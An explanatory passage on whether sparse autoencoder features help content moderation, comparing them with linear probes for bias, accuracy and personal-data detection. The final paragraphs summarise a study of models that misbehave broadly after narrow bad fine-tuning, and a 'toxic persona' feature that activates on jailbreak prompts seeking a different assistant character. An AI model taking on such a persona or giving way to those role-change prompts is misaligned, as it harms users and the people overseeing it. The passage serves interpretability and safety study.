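Inspecting features could also help with bias. If a feature for the word "gay" appeared among the toxic features, a moderator could remove it from the Qwen team's rule and see at once which flags disappeared, whereas a linear probe has no separate part for that word to remove. But the moderator would need accurate descriptions of the features, and Smith and colleagues note that features often don't match a clear explanation, especially when they fire weakly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found that simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that a linear probe scores highest, could reveal accidental patterns and bad labels about as well as sparse autoencoders.

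Some evidence on accuracy also favors SAEs. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* reports that SAE probes beat other approaches at finding personal data when the training examples were synthetic and the test data real. The SAE probes also did better in languages other than English and with noisy labels. Moderators face the same difficulties, but finding names and addresses is a different task from judging insults, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* includes the objection that using the same layer for every task may be unfair to SAEs, because a concept may correspond to a few features in one layer and many in another.

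SAEs can also reveal features that nobody thought to label. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, examines models that start misbehaving broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers named one feature "toxic persona". It was the most effective of those tested at steering the original model towards such behaviour. Among pretraining texts, it activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and among jailbreak prompts, on those that try to give the assistant a different character.

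The researchers interpret the feature as representing a simulated character with consistent traits rather than any single trait. It therefore differs from the features that Goyal and colleagues or the Qwen team used to detect and reduce toxic language. A passage in a novel where a villain politely recommends a poison might activate the persona feature even though it contains no insult. A football fan's comment calling the referee an idiot is toxic but might not activate it.
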